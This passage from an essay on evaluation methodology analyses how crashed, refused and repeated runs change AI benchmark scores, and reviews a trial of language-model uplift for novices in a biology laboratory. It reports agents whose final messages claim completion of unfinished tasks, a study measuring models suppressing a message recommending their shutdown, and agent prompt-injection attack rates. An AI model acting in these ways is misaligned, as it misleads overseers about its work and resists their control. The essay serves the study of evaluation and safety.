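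Formatting errors also made a large difference. Another 94 files had the right content under the wrong labels, such as a renamed field, so the software rejected them. A script could recover every ranking in them without guessing. With refusals already excluded, scoring the recovered rankings moved Claude Opus 5 from ninth place to second and ByteDance's Doubao from last to seventh. A team that wants to measure scientific judgement should recover such files, but a laboratory whose software needs the exact format would care about the original failures.

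Tu and colleagues also used the other models' scores to test whether the excluded tasks were unusually hard. The other 11 configurations scored 0.049 lower on the tasks missing for Fable 5.1 than on the tasks it completed (95 percent interval −0.130 to 0.033). For Opus 5.5, the other configurations scored 0.023 lower on the missing tasks. Neither difference was statistically detectable. Moonshot's Kimi-K3.1-Pro left no usable file on five tasks that were clearly easier for the other configurations, which scored 0.178 higher on them than on the rest.

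To correct for such differences, they treat each score as the sum of the task's easiness and the configuration's strength. They estimate both from all the scored runs and calculate what each configuration would average over all 100 tasks. Fable 5.1 falls from 0.453 to 0.421, and from second place to fourth. Opus 5.5 stays first at 0.478.

This correction for difficulty is reasonable, but it assumes that a configuration's advantage is the same on every kind of task. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused every medicine task, and most of their scored tasks are in materials science. If either is relatively weak in medicine, no calculation from these data could reveal it. The comparison with other models has the same limitation, because a task that is easy for them may be hard for the model that refused it.

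Restricting the ranking to shared tasks gives every configuration the same denominator but discards most of the data. Only 28 tasks were completed by all 13 configurations, and 20 of those are in materials science. The top six are the same as in the adjusted ranking, which gives some support to the division into two groups. This agreement is not evidence about medicine, and the order within each group remains uncertain.

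The table compares the rules in the main scores of four of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Refusal or "don't know" | Timeout without an answer | Unreadable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| JMed48k, Xun and colleagues | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| BioSecBench-Surveillance, Bhasin and colleagues | Excluded | Wrong | Wrong |
| AusClinBench, Epstein | Not correct, with a separate rate | Excluded | Excluded |
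| Science Prediction Universe, Tu and colleagues | Excluded | Excluded | Scored if a script can recover the ranking |

### Which rule suits which question

When an evaluation measures what a model can do, the treatment of a missing result depends on its cause. A crash at the provider is not evidence about the model, so the team should exclude the item or run it again under a rule fixed in advance. A timeout is evidence if the agent caused it by choosing a poor method and the limit was generous, as it was in BioSecBench-Surveillance. A refusal leaves the model's ability unknown. The team should report accuracy on attempted tasks together with the refusal rate and the bounds, because accuracy alone covers only the tasks the model did not refuse.

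A hospital or laboratory that wants to know how useful a product is should count a refusal as a failure, because its staff would get no answer. The low places of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 are informative for this purpose, since a biologist using either model in the tested set-up would have received no ranking for most tasks, however good the model's judgement may be. The customer should also count faults at the provider as failures if it would use the same provider.

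Even then, a missing answer may do more or less harm than a wrong one. In AusClinBench, Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 54.7 percent of the questions correctly and declined 20.4 percent. It was right on 68.8 percent of the questions it answered, and it gave fewer confident wrong answers than ten models with higher accuracy. This could be an advantage in a clinic where a person takes over whenever the software declines, but a single score under either rule would conceal it. Epstein therefore reports correct answers, declined answers and confident errors separately. He tested Haiku through a different service from most of the other models, which may explain some of the declined answers.

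To rank models, a team needs to score them all on the same items or make a defensible adjustment, such as the one by Tu and colleagues. It also needs to use the same rule for every model when counting items that crashed, timed out or were refused. If different reasonable rules produce different orders, the team should report that the order is undecided.

Counting missing items as failures is cautious only when a high score is good news. In a test of dangerous abilities, it makes the model look safer than it may be, because every crash lowers the score. The cautious figure for such a test is the upper bound, (s + m)/n, which counts missing items as successes.

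The same applies to tests of resistance to attack. AgentDojo measures how often attacks on AI agents succeed, and *What Does an Evaluation License?* (Qin and Tong, 2026) recalculates its results under several documented rules. For Gemini 2.0, the attack rate is 20.8 percent under the published rule and 14.1 percent over all runs. The model looks a third less vulnerable only because the same successful attacks are divided by a larger number of runs. GPT-4o-mini's rate is 27.2 percent under both rules, so Gemini looks less vulnerable than GPT-4o-mini either way. A disputed third rule, which takes account of whether the agent did its ordinary work, reverses their order, with 32.0 percent for Gemini and 19.7 percent for GPT-4o-mini. The full ranking therefore depends on the rule, although Claude 3.5 has the lowest rate under all five rules that the paper examines.

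### When missing items leave an effect intact

Some studies measure how much a change in the situation alters a model's behaviour, and these effects can be more robust than the scores they are calculated from. In *Propensity Inference*, a preregistered study at the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) measured what leads models to act in ways people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommends shutting the model down. They randomly varied 12 features of the situation, including whether the model was threatened with replacement, and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. About 6 percent of the samples failed.

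Missing 6 percent of the samples would be a serious gap in an estimate of how often bad behaviour occurs, because such behaviour is rare. If it appears in 2 percent of the completed samples, the rate across all samples could be anywhere from 1.9 to 7.9 percent, a fourfold range.

But the study estimates odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds with and without some feature. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 samples with a threat and in 50 of 1,000 without one. The odds are 100/900 and 50/950, and their ratio is 2.1. Suppose crashes then destroy half of the samples with misbehaviour in both groups and none of the others. The measured rates fall from 10 and 5 percent to 5.3 and 2.6 percent. The odds become 50/900 and 25/950, but their ratio is still 2.1.

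So the odds ratio stays accurate even when failures depend on the behaviour, as long as they do so to the same degree in both groups. It would be distorted if, for example, misbehaving samples crashed only under threat. Random assignment doesn't rule this out, because the feature itself can cause crashes. One of the 12 features is a large amount of irrelevant text, which might well cause more timeouts. An audit of errors therefore needs to count the failures and compare failure rates across the values of each feature. Equal rates are reassuring but don't prove that the same kinds of sample went missing.

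When only one outcome is missing, a team can calculate the result for each value it could have had. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has one unreadable reply among the 137 unaided questions in AusClinBench. Its score is 73.7 percent if that answer was wrong and 74.5 percent if it was right, so no conclusion about the model depends on it. One outcome can matter far more in a small experiment. Suppose 8 of 10 attempts succeed with a new tool and 4 of 9 succeed without it, with the tenth attempt without it missing. The tool's advantage is 30 percentage points if the missing attempt succeeded and 40 if it failed. A team that reports both figures doesn't have to argue about why the attempt failed to produce a result.

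Stricter rules can withhold a result even when the missing answers could not change it. Epstein had decided in advance to test whether the leading model's accuracy was measurably above or below a threshold, but his software gives no verdict while any answer is missing, and 38 were. The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, had a result on all 137 unaided questions, so the gaps could not affect its score, and Epstein applied the test by hand. The verdict was still undecided because the confidence interval, from 87.1 to 96.0 percent, included the threshold of 95 percent. A better automatic rule would check whether any possible values of the missing answers could change the verdict.

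### Results that are neither zero nor a score

Sometimes so much is missing that no rule for the denominator can produce a useful number. Qin and Tong encountered this problem on a large scale in Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations for Inspect, the testing software that the UK AI Security Institute develops with Meridian Labs. In one fixed version of the collection, they found 124 evaluations that met their criteria. For each, they tried to reconstruct a published claim from the surviving evidence, without rerunning any model.

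They succeeded in 14 cases and stopped in 110. In 47 of the 110, the evidence was not securely linked to the claim. In 35, the results needed for a comparison were missing, and in nine, the decisions of an AI judge had not been preserved. For every case, they recorded the first missing item and the minimum needed to continue.

The census reconstructed 14 of 124 claims and stopped on the other 110. A stop should not be scored as zero, because it does not show that the benchmark is bad or that the published claim is false. Reporting that "only 14 of 124 claims are correct" would therefore be a misreading. Leaving out the 110 would also mislead, because a reader who saw only the 14 reconstructed claims might conclude that old results are generally easy to check. Qin and Tong also refuse to fill the gaps with fresh runs, since a new run can't show what happened in the old one, even if it answers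 a new question. The census covers one version of one collection, and they do not present it as an estimate for the whole field.

The same distinction applies within a single evaluation. In the census, an interrupted model run on a 78-task benchmark is neither zero nor a score. Suppose such a run stopped after 30 tasks, with 18 solved. Recording 0 percent would treat the interruption as evidence that the model can't do the tasks. Recording 60 percent would assume that the other 48 tasks were no harder. The score on the full benchmark could be anywhere from 23 to 85 percent, a range almost useless for comparing models. The best leaderboard entry is "incomplete", with the number of tasks solved (18) and attempted (30) beside it.

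A team could misuse a third category of this kind by moving disappointing runs into it. The team should therefore define the category by recorded causes, such as a server error or a lost connection, so that somebody can apply the definition without seeing the score. It should also publish the number of runs in the category for each model.

### Who decides that a run finished

These rules all depend on knowing how each run ended, and the agent's own account is an unreliable guide. In FrontierChallenge, 641 of the 849 agent runs that did not pass, or about three in four, ended with a message worded as if the task were complete. Some of those agents may have finished the task but got it wrong, while others may have stopped with part of it undone. The last message reads much the same in both cases, so a team that sorted runs by it would count incomplete runs as finished.

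An answer file doesn't settle whether a run should be scored, either. In *Science Prediction Universe*, five runs that ended in refusals and one that ran out of memory left files that the grading software accepted. Tu and colleagues excluded all six from their main analysis because the records showed how the runs had ended. But they scored nine runs that reached the eight-hour limit after writing a file, and five that ended early with a valid one.

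Some runs ended with a valid file that contained no prediction. The benchmark's rules required agents to stop if they came across the published results of the experiment. Some agents that stopped for this reason, and a few others, submitted the experiments in the order they had received them. Tu and colleagues counted 22 such runs on 15 tasks. The order was random, so these files score about 0 on average. They look like poor predictions in the table of results, and they lower the average of any configuration that otherwise predicts better than chance.

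Evaluators can tell these cases apart only from the log. The testing software can record what ended each run (the agent, a time or step limit, a memory fault, the provider or a refusal), when the agent last changed its answer file and whether that file meets the required format. If the software assigns each run's category from these records before calculating the score, neither the agent's closing message nor the team's hopes for the result can affect the denominator.

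## When a stopped run may be repeated

Instead of arguing over how to count a crashed attempt, a team can run it again. This fills the gap, but it can also bias the score. Take a model that passes a task in 50 percent of its attempts. A fifth of its failing attempts crash before the software records a result, and its passing attempts never crash. Out of 100 attempts, 50 pass, 40 fail and 10 crash. When the team repeats those 10, on average 5 pass, 4 fail and 1 crashes again. Once every attempt has finished, the expected pass rate is

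0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.5/0.9,

or 55.6 percent. Every round of repeats produces five passes for every four failures, so further rounds do not correct the error.

Dropping the crashed attempts would give the same 55.6 percent (50 of 90), but the team would have to report that 10 results are missing, and readers could then work out bounds of 50 and 60 percent. After the repeats, the table has 100 results for 100 planned attempts, so readers have no reason to suspect a problem.

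More generally, let p be the true pass rate, c the chance that a failing attempt crashes and d the chance that a passing attempt crashes. If the team repeats every crashed attempt until it finishes, the expected rate is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − c)].

This equals p when c = d, so repetition is harmless if the crash does not depend on the outcome. This condition has to hold within each task, but crash rates can differ between tasks, for example by being higher on hard ones. Suppose a model passes 80 percent of attempts on 50 easy tasks and 20 percent on 50 hard ones, and a fifth of the attempts on hard tasks crash whether or not they would have passed. Repeating the crashed attempts gives the correct average of 50 percent, while dropping them gives 53.3 percent (48 of 90).

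Repeating an attempt is also harmless if the repeat is certain to have the same result the original would have had. An attempt that would have failed if it hadn't crashed will eventually be repeated to completion, and the team will count it as a failure. The bias in the first example arises because each repeat gives the model a new chance to pass.

The formula also covers runs that people stop. If researchers abandon and restart a fifth of the runs that are going badly, c is 0.2 even though no software has crashed.

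### Restarting before any results exist

A restart is easiest to defend when the stopped run produced no answers. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested whether Claude Opus 5 is more likely to adopt an unsupported claim when it comes from a software tool. Two of his preregistered runs each stopped after three requests because every connection failed. He kept the six requests and the error records, closed both runs and left them out of every denominator. He then investigated the connection fault outside the experiment and registered two replacement runs with new seeds and identifiers.

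No answers had arrived, so they could not have influenced the decision to restart, though Bronder concedes that some requests may still have reached the provider. The results of the replacements are also reassuring. One met its preregistered criterion, as the model adopted the false claim in 7 of 24 conversations against 0 of 24. In the other, the tool result persuaded the model in 57 of 60 conversations and plain text in all 60, so the predicted advantage for tool results did not appear. A researcher who repeated runs until he liked the result would probably have repeated that one.

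Bronder lists 20 records from the whole project, including pilots, connection tests and a run in which the provider refused 34 of 36 conversations. A mechanical scan of his files found 19 of the 20, and the one it missed was an empty pilot folder. Outsiders cannot repeat the scan because the raw records contain account and network details and are therefore private.

*Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), a study of models that predict the flight of small drones, describes a stopped run. The researchers changed how the software loaded its data, recorded the change as a dated amendment and restarted all the seeds. They had at least timed part of the stopped run, but they report that they had not looked at any scientific measurement. Running time is usually safe to look at, unless good and bad results take different amounts of time.

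### New seeds or old seeds

A seed is a number from which software generates its random choices. The same software with the same seed makes the same choices again. If the seed determines the whole result, nobody can get a better result by restarting with the old seed.

Xu, Chen and Li (2026) used old seeds for this purpose in *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification*. They tested whether world models, which predict how a system will develop, respond to the actions taken in it. Their seeds came from a public beacon, a service that publishes random numbers at scheduled times. They used the first number due at least two minutes after the minute in which they registered the plan, so they could not have known the seeds when they wrote it.

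Integrity checks stopped one of the team's tests twice. Before resuming each time, the team posted a dated note on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, listing what the software had and had not yet computed. Readers can check the dates and judge from the notes how much the team could have known before resuming. The team kept the stopped runs and restarted with the seeds from the same beacon number. A later number would have given the team a second draw, possibly after it had seen some of the first. The first unit of data came out exactly as before, which is some evidence that the repairs had not changed the calculation.

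Two of the three researchers, Xu and Chen, also worked on *What Does a Harness Repair?*, which tests language models on their own hardware. One of its evaluations stopped after recording a few responses. The team moved these to a separate folder of failed attempts, excluded them from every analysis and reran the evaluation from the beginning, with the same requests on a copy of the original machine. To test the copy, they compared 900 calls per model with earlier output, and every token matched.

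Restarting from the beginning would be riskier with a model whose answers vary, because a team that had seen a poor partial score could discard it and hope for a better one. Here the models ran without random sampling, so any response the team had already seen should have come back unchanged. An outsider could confirm this by comparing the stored partial run with the new one, but would need access to both.

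Reusing a seed does not guarantee identical output. When the same team moved a model to a different kind of graphics processor, 58 percent of its token sequences changed, although the study's verdicts stayed the same. Researchers cannot control a provider's computers. Bronder's seeds determined the requests sent to Claude but not its answers, so reusing them would not have reproduced a lost response. One of his old seeds was also defective because a programming error had set it to 32 zero bytes. New seeds and identifiers were the better choice in his case because they kept the failed and replacement runs separate.

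### Repeating a run or leaving the gap

In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to interpret 15 invented psychotherapy cases and measured how much the interpretations differed. In each of 450 runs, they requested one text from every model. If a model returned nothing usable, the software tried up to four more times. If those attempts also failed, the team left the text missing, calculated the run's result from the remaining models and recorded which model was absent.

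This happened in 40 runs, 38 of them because of the same model. The failures fell within one continuous stretch of the schedule, which suggests a temporary fault at the provider. The team decided not to repeat these runs afterwards. The plan did not provide for later repeats, so repeating only the failed runs would have treated them differently from the others. The new texts would also have come from a different period.

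The second reason matters because a provider can change a model without notice. Bronder gave Claude the same kind of conversation on 9 and 13 August, and Claude adopted 14 of 24 false claims from tool results on the first date and 7 of 24 on the second. The difference may be due to chance. Two tests that Bronder chose afterwards gave p-values of 0.080 and 0.021. If the model had changed, texts from the second date could not have fairly replaced those missing from the first.

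Leaving the gaps unfilled had little effect on Vega-Barbas and colleagues' result. The identity of the model explained 47.2 percent of the variation in how far a text differed from the others, and 49.5 percent when they left out the one model with many missing texts. They fixed their rule for gaps before collecting data, but acknowledge that it was not part of the sealed registration. They released the code, the texts and the results of each run, so readers can find the gaps and recalculate the effect.

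A later exclusion changed their results far more. The team noticed extreme values caused by broken texts, such as endless repetitions of one character. The software had accepted these because it checked only that a response was not empty. The team wrote mechanical criteria that did not depend on the model's name or score, and removed 78 texts. This raised the share of variation explained by the model's identity from about 12 to 47 percent, mostly because the random variation shrank. The criteria look reasonable, and removing a text does not generate a new one, but the team decided on the exclusion after seeing the results.

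In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) compared their employer Wajo's assistant, Fo, with other systems on simulated errands. If the test set-up rather than the agent decided the outcome, they ran the errand again with a clean account and replaced the failed run with the repeat. If the two AI graders disagreed, they left the run unmeasured and did not repeat it.

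Replacing a run is right if the set-up really was at fault, but evaluators may blame the set-up for some of the agent's own failures. If they did so for a tenth of the failures of an agent that completes 70 percent of its errands, its score would rise to 72.2 percent (0.70/0.97). There is no evidence that this happened at Wajo, and such an error could not explain Fo's lead of 71 to 42 percent over the open-source assistant OpenClaw. But the published counts do not separate these replacements from the rest, so readers cannot tell how many there were.

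The paper does count another kind of repeat. Different companies can serve the model GLM 5.3 Flash, and the team wanted all its answers to come from one company. It therefore repeated runs that another company had partly served, with 53 reruns for a system that had 882 runs in total. The rule for choosing among attempts did not depend on the score, but repeating these runs still raises the score if failing runs tend to be longer, because a longer run makes more calls and is more likely to reach another company.

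Olieslagers and colleagues report that dropping all the affected runs did not change any of the main comparisons. This does little to rule out bias, because dropping runs can produce the same bias as repeating them. They kept the original runs, so they could check better by counting those instead. Any such bias would have favoured a competitor of Fo.

### A procedure for deciding

These cases suggest the following order of decisions.

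1. If the data are complete and only a later step failed, repair that step and leave the data alone. In another test by Xu and colleagues, the software generated all 5,392 units and then crashed while writing the file with the verdict. They corrected one data conversion, recorded the change and calculated the verdict from the stored results.
2. If data are missing, keep the stopped run. Before doing anything else, record the date, the cause, what the software had computed and who had seen it.
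3. If the agent caused the stop, for example by using up its allowance of steps, count the result and do not repeat the run. *EnvOS* (2026), a method for testing agents that operate computers, has this rule.
4. If the records show an outside cause that does not depend on the outcome, repeat the run under a rule written before anyone saw a score. Use the old seeds if they reproduce the output, and otherwise register new ones. Set a limit on repeats, as in *EnvOS*, which allows two replacements for each combination of conditions and six for each block of runs.
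5. If somebody has seen the scores and no earlier rule covers the case, or if the model may have changed since, leave the gap and report the bounds.

Some events could fall under either the third or the fourth step. *EnvOS* changes the agent's situation partway through a task, but in some runs the change never happens. One of its two task sets counts such a run as a failure, and the other replaces it. Either rule is defensible if the team chooses it in advance, as this team did.

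### When nobody knows why the run failed

The procedure does not settle what to do when the cause of a crash is unknown, because the team cannot tell whether the crash depended on the outcome. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, which tested whether cutting off internet access makes grading software reject program repairs that a benchmark had previously accepted. In an extension to 63 more tasks, they ran each repair three times under normal conditions and three times without internet access. As a control, the benchmark's own solution had to pass all three normal runs.

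The benchmark's solution to one task crashed in one of those normal runs. Two accepted repairs, one of them for the same task, each crashed once under the restriction, with the same error message. Since the error also occurred without the restriction, the restriction could not be the only cause, but it might have made the crash more frequent.

Because the crashes were intermittent, any of these runs would probably have passed if repeated. Repeating only the control would probably have produced a valid study with rejections on 2 of 59 tasks. Repeating all three crashed runs would probably have produced no rejections, the result the team had predicted. Ding and colleagues repeated none of the runs, kept the task and declared the extension inconclusive, as their registered rule required.

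They suggest that future studies run the benchmark's solution a fixed number of times under normal conditions and exclude tasks on which it crashes. The results would then apply only to the more stable tasks, and the check would still miss some rare faults. A crash that occurs in one run in 20 has about a 60 percent chance of never appearing in 10 runs.

To find out whether the restriction contributes to crashes, a team would have to measure the crash rate under both conditions. Distinguishing a rate of 5 percent from one of 10 percent takes roughly 430 independent runs under each condition, at the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. Three runs under each are far too few, even if one of them is repeated.

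## A completed trial with a null result: novices in a biology laboratory

A study can finish on schedule with nearly complete data and still not answer its main question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Governments and AI companies worry that models could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Models score well on written biology tests, but those tests can't show whether a beginner with a chatbot would succeed in a laboratory.

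Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on low-risk versions of such tasks. They had 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-six of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

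Before the work began, Hong and colleagues registered their primary measurement, the share of each group that completed all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). They later lowered the threshold for success in virus production and replaced the planned statistical test with Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small counts. They disclosed both changes and made them before the analysts knew which group each participant was in, so they couldn't have chosen either change to favour one group.

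### Nine completions among 153 people

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). The one-sided p-value is 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, the group using them would do at least this well about 76 percent of the time.

The team counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed more than four sessions as non-completers and kept them in the denominators. Without them, the counts are 4 of 64 and 5 of 64, so including them hardly affects the comparison.

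The uncertainty in the difference can be calculated from the counts. Wilson's method, which works for small counts, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 12.6 percent for the group with models and 2.8 to 14.5 percent for the internet group. If p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates, u₁ the upper limit for the first group and l₂ the lower limit for the second, the upper limit for the difference is

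(p₁ − p₂) + √[(u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²].

In percentage points, the upper limit is −1.4 + √(7.4² + 3.7²), or 6.9. The matching formula for the lower limit gives −9.9. The data are therefore compatible with anything from about 10 fewer completions per 100 people to about 7 more.

The group with models had four completions and the internet group had five. One more completion with models would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put the group with models ahead. For its lead to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, it would have needed 13 completions.

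### What the trial could have detected

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for a power of 90 percent. From pilot work, they assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the other group would complete the core tasks. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

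The value 1.645 comes from the 5 percent threshold of a one-sided test and 1.282 from the 90 percent power. The formula gives 72, close to the 75 or so the team planned for.

At those rates, about 14 people in one group and 31 in the other would have finished. The pilot assumption for cell culture was accurate (53 percent expected in the internet group, 55 percent observed). But only 18 percent of that group succeeded at cloning, compared with the 58.5 percent the team expected, and only 12 percent succeeded at virus production, compared with an expected 42 percent.

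Using the internet group's actual completion rate, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had 36 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 3. Those odds ratios correspond to true completion rates of about 12 and 17 percent with language models. So if the models had nearly doubled the completion rate, the trial would have had an almost two-in-three chance of missing the effect.

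The smallest detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a chosen probability, often 80 percent. In this trial, it was an increase from 6.6 percent to roughly 20 percent, or a tripling. Under the planning assumptions, it would have been slightly less than a doubling.

Power is useful for planning a study but a poor way to interpret its results. Campbell and Gustafson (2017) warn in *Conditional Equivalence Testing* that high power alone does not make a non-significant result evidence of no effect. The confidence interval is more informative because it is calculated from the results.

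### How large an effect the data exclude

Researchers can truthfully say they detected no effect after any non-significant result, even in a study with only three participants. The claim that any effect is smaller than X is stronger because it requires evidence against larger effects. Researchers can check it with an equivalence test, in which they choose a margin X below which a difference would be too small to matter, then test whether the data exclude larger differences.

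Campbell and Gustafson combine this with the ordinary test. If the 95 percent interval excludes zero, the result is positive. If it doesn't, the researcher calculates a 90 percent interval, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level. The result is negative if the whole 90 percent interval lies between −X and X, and inconclusive otherwise.

The 90 percent interval for the laboratory trial, calculated by the same method as above, is −8.3 to 5.4 percentage points. The result would be negative with a margin of 10 points but inconclusive with a margin of 5 points. It would also be inconclusive if the margin were a doubling of the completion rate, because the ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 2.62, and the 90 percent interval also includes 2.

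The trial therefore supports the claim that no effect was detected, but it can rule out only large effects. It excludes the 21.6-point gain that the team had planned for and the 15-point gain that experts and experienced forecasters had predicted in a companion survey, but not a doubling.

Hong and colleagues designed the trial to look for a benefit and report no equivalence margin. Campbell and Gustafson don't require researchers to set the margin before a study, but anyone who sets it after seeing these intervals can pick one that gives the conclusion they want.

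*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, counts help from a model as "material" if the improvement is statistically significant and large enough to matter. It calls for thresholds to be set in advance. This approach protects against false alarms, but it can still give false reassurance because a small trial will seldom find a significant improvement even if one exists. A developer that wants to claim its model gives no material help should also show that the upper limit of the interval is below the threshold.

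### Results for the individual tasks

The secondary outcomes were success rates for the three core tasks and a later task, RNA quantification. The table also includes micropipetting, the warm-up exercise.

| Task | With models (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) | Difference in points (95 percent interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 63 | 59 | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 0.329 |
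| Cell culture | 53 | 42 | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 | 14 | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 14 | 9 | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 8 | 5 | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 0.290 |

Cell culture is the task where the models are most likely to have helped. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02). Among people who attended regularly, 51 of 64 succeeded with models and 40 of 64 without (p = 0.025), but that comparison is less reliable because access to the models could have affected who kept attending.

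Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks. With four independent secondary tests and no real effects, at least one p-value of 0.059 or lower would occur about 22 percent of the time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which none of these results meets. Hong and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that access to language models "did improve cell culture performance", where "may have improved" would be more accurate.

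The team also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A few capable people can therefore put their group ahead at many steps.

### The estimate of 1.4

Only nine people completed the core sequence, but participants succeeded 279 times across the five individual tasks. Because completions were so rare, Hong and colleagues ran an unplanned analysis that used all of these successes. Their regression treats the log odds of success as the sum of the task's difficulty, the person's skill and the benefit of language models on that task. It assumes that the five benefits come from a common distribution, so the estimate for a task with few successes also draws on results from the other tasks.

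The team used the fitted regression to predict how new participants would do on a new task of the same kind. The predicted success rate with language models was 1.42 times the rate without them, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the regression and its starting assumptions are right, there is a 95 percent probability that the true ratio lies in that range. Under the same assumptions, the probability that the models help at all is 85.5 percent.

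The main weakness is that five tasks give little information about how much the benefit varies between tasks, so a prediction for a sixth task depends heavily on the assumed distribution. Hong and colleagues got broadly similar pooled estimates from three other regressions, but these used the same five tasks.

The estimate also applies to one typical task, not to completing the whole sequence. For the core sequence, the same regression gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. By coincidence, the intervals for the typical task and the primary comparison have the same upper limit, 2.62.

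The paper's abstract and the heading of the relevant section both call the analysis behind the estimate post hoc, meaning that the team devised it after seeing the results. The label is missing from the discussion, where the authors offer the upper limit of 2.6 as a baseline for policy.

Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, published a summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, which doesn't explain where its range for the benefit comes from. It gives the completion rates of 5 and 7 percent, then puts the benefit for the average novice between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range comes from the post-hoc regression, but a reader would naturally take it as the uncertainty in the comparison of 5 and 7 percent, for which the interval starts at 0.24.

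### How others described the result

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the models gave "no significant uplift" and that four people with models completed the core tasks, one fewer than in the other group. Both statements are correct, and the counts help, but a newspaper reader may take "significant" to mean "important" and conclude that the trial found little or no benefit.

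*BioTIER* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for refusals, reports the null result but advises caution because so many people in both groups failed that the trial lost statistical power. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports the null result alongside "modest gains in intermediate progress". The blog post *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) mistakenly applies the 1.4 figure to "step-by-step advancement". That figure is a ratio of success rates for whole tasks, and Hong and colleagues analysed progress through the steps separately.

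According to the original paper's abstract, the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures but were "associated with a modest performance benefit". The first claim goes further than the primary comparison supports, since many people would call a doubling substantial. The second is too definite, since the benefit is only probable. Active Site claims "some confidence" that there was no large effect, which is fair if "large" means the gain the forecasters expected.

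### Whether to stress the null or the estimate

The argument for stressing the null result is that the team chose the primary comparison before anyone started work. That comparison also comes closest to the feared outcome, because someone who fails at any of the three core tasks has not produced a virus. The team chose the pooled analysis after seeing that completions were rare, and its interval is consistent with no benefit. Preregistration loses much of its value if readers let a promising secondary result replace a disappointing primary one.

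However, the primary comparison had little chance of detecting even a doubling, so its lack of significance is weak evidence of no benefit. The pooled analysis uses far more of the data. Policymakers who take "not significant" to mean "safe" may relax precautions too early. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* favours estimates with intervals over a verdict of significant or not, which supports reporting the size of the possible benefit.

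A summary of the trial should give the null result first, always with its interval: the trial detected no increase in completion, but the true rate with models could be anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it. The summary should also include the later analysis of single tasks, which suggests a benefit of about 1.4 times, though there may be no benefit. Someone who has to plan now can reasonably use 1.4 as a working estimate, but it is not a confirmed finding.

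### Newer models

Even a precise null result from 2025 would not settle the question for 2026 models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) argue that wrong advice from the models held some participants back. In the original coding, 56 people in the group that had access to models chose the right materials for the cloning task. From these participants' notebooks, the researchers found only 29 whose final attempt could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

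Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect a new trial might show a larger benefit. This is plausible, but the other participants might still have failed with correct advice, and the counts cover only one task in one group.

No completed laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either the company's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work, and it measured Beam's benefit relative to another model rather than to the internet. Reflection reports that laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

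If a new trial used the same primary measurement and the internet group again had a completion rate of 6.6 percent, it would need nearly 350 people per group, by the formula above, for a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A smaller trial would need a primary measurement that more novices can reach, such as completing a late step in the sequence, but success on it would be weaker evidence that a novice could finish the whole process.

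## A study that stopped because its AI judge was unreliable

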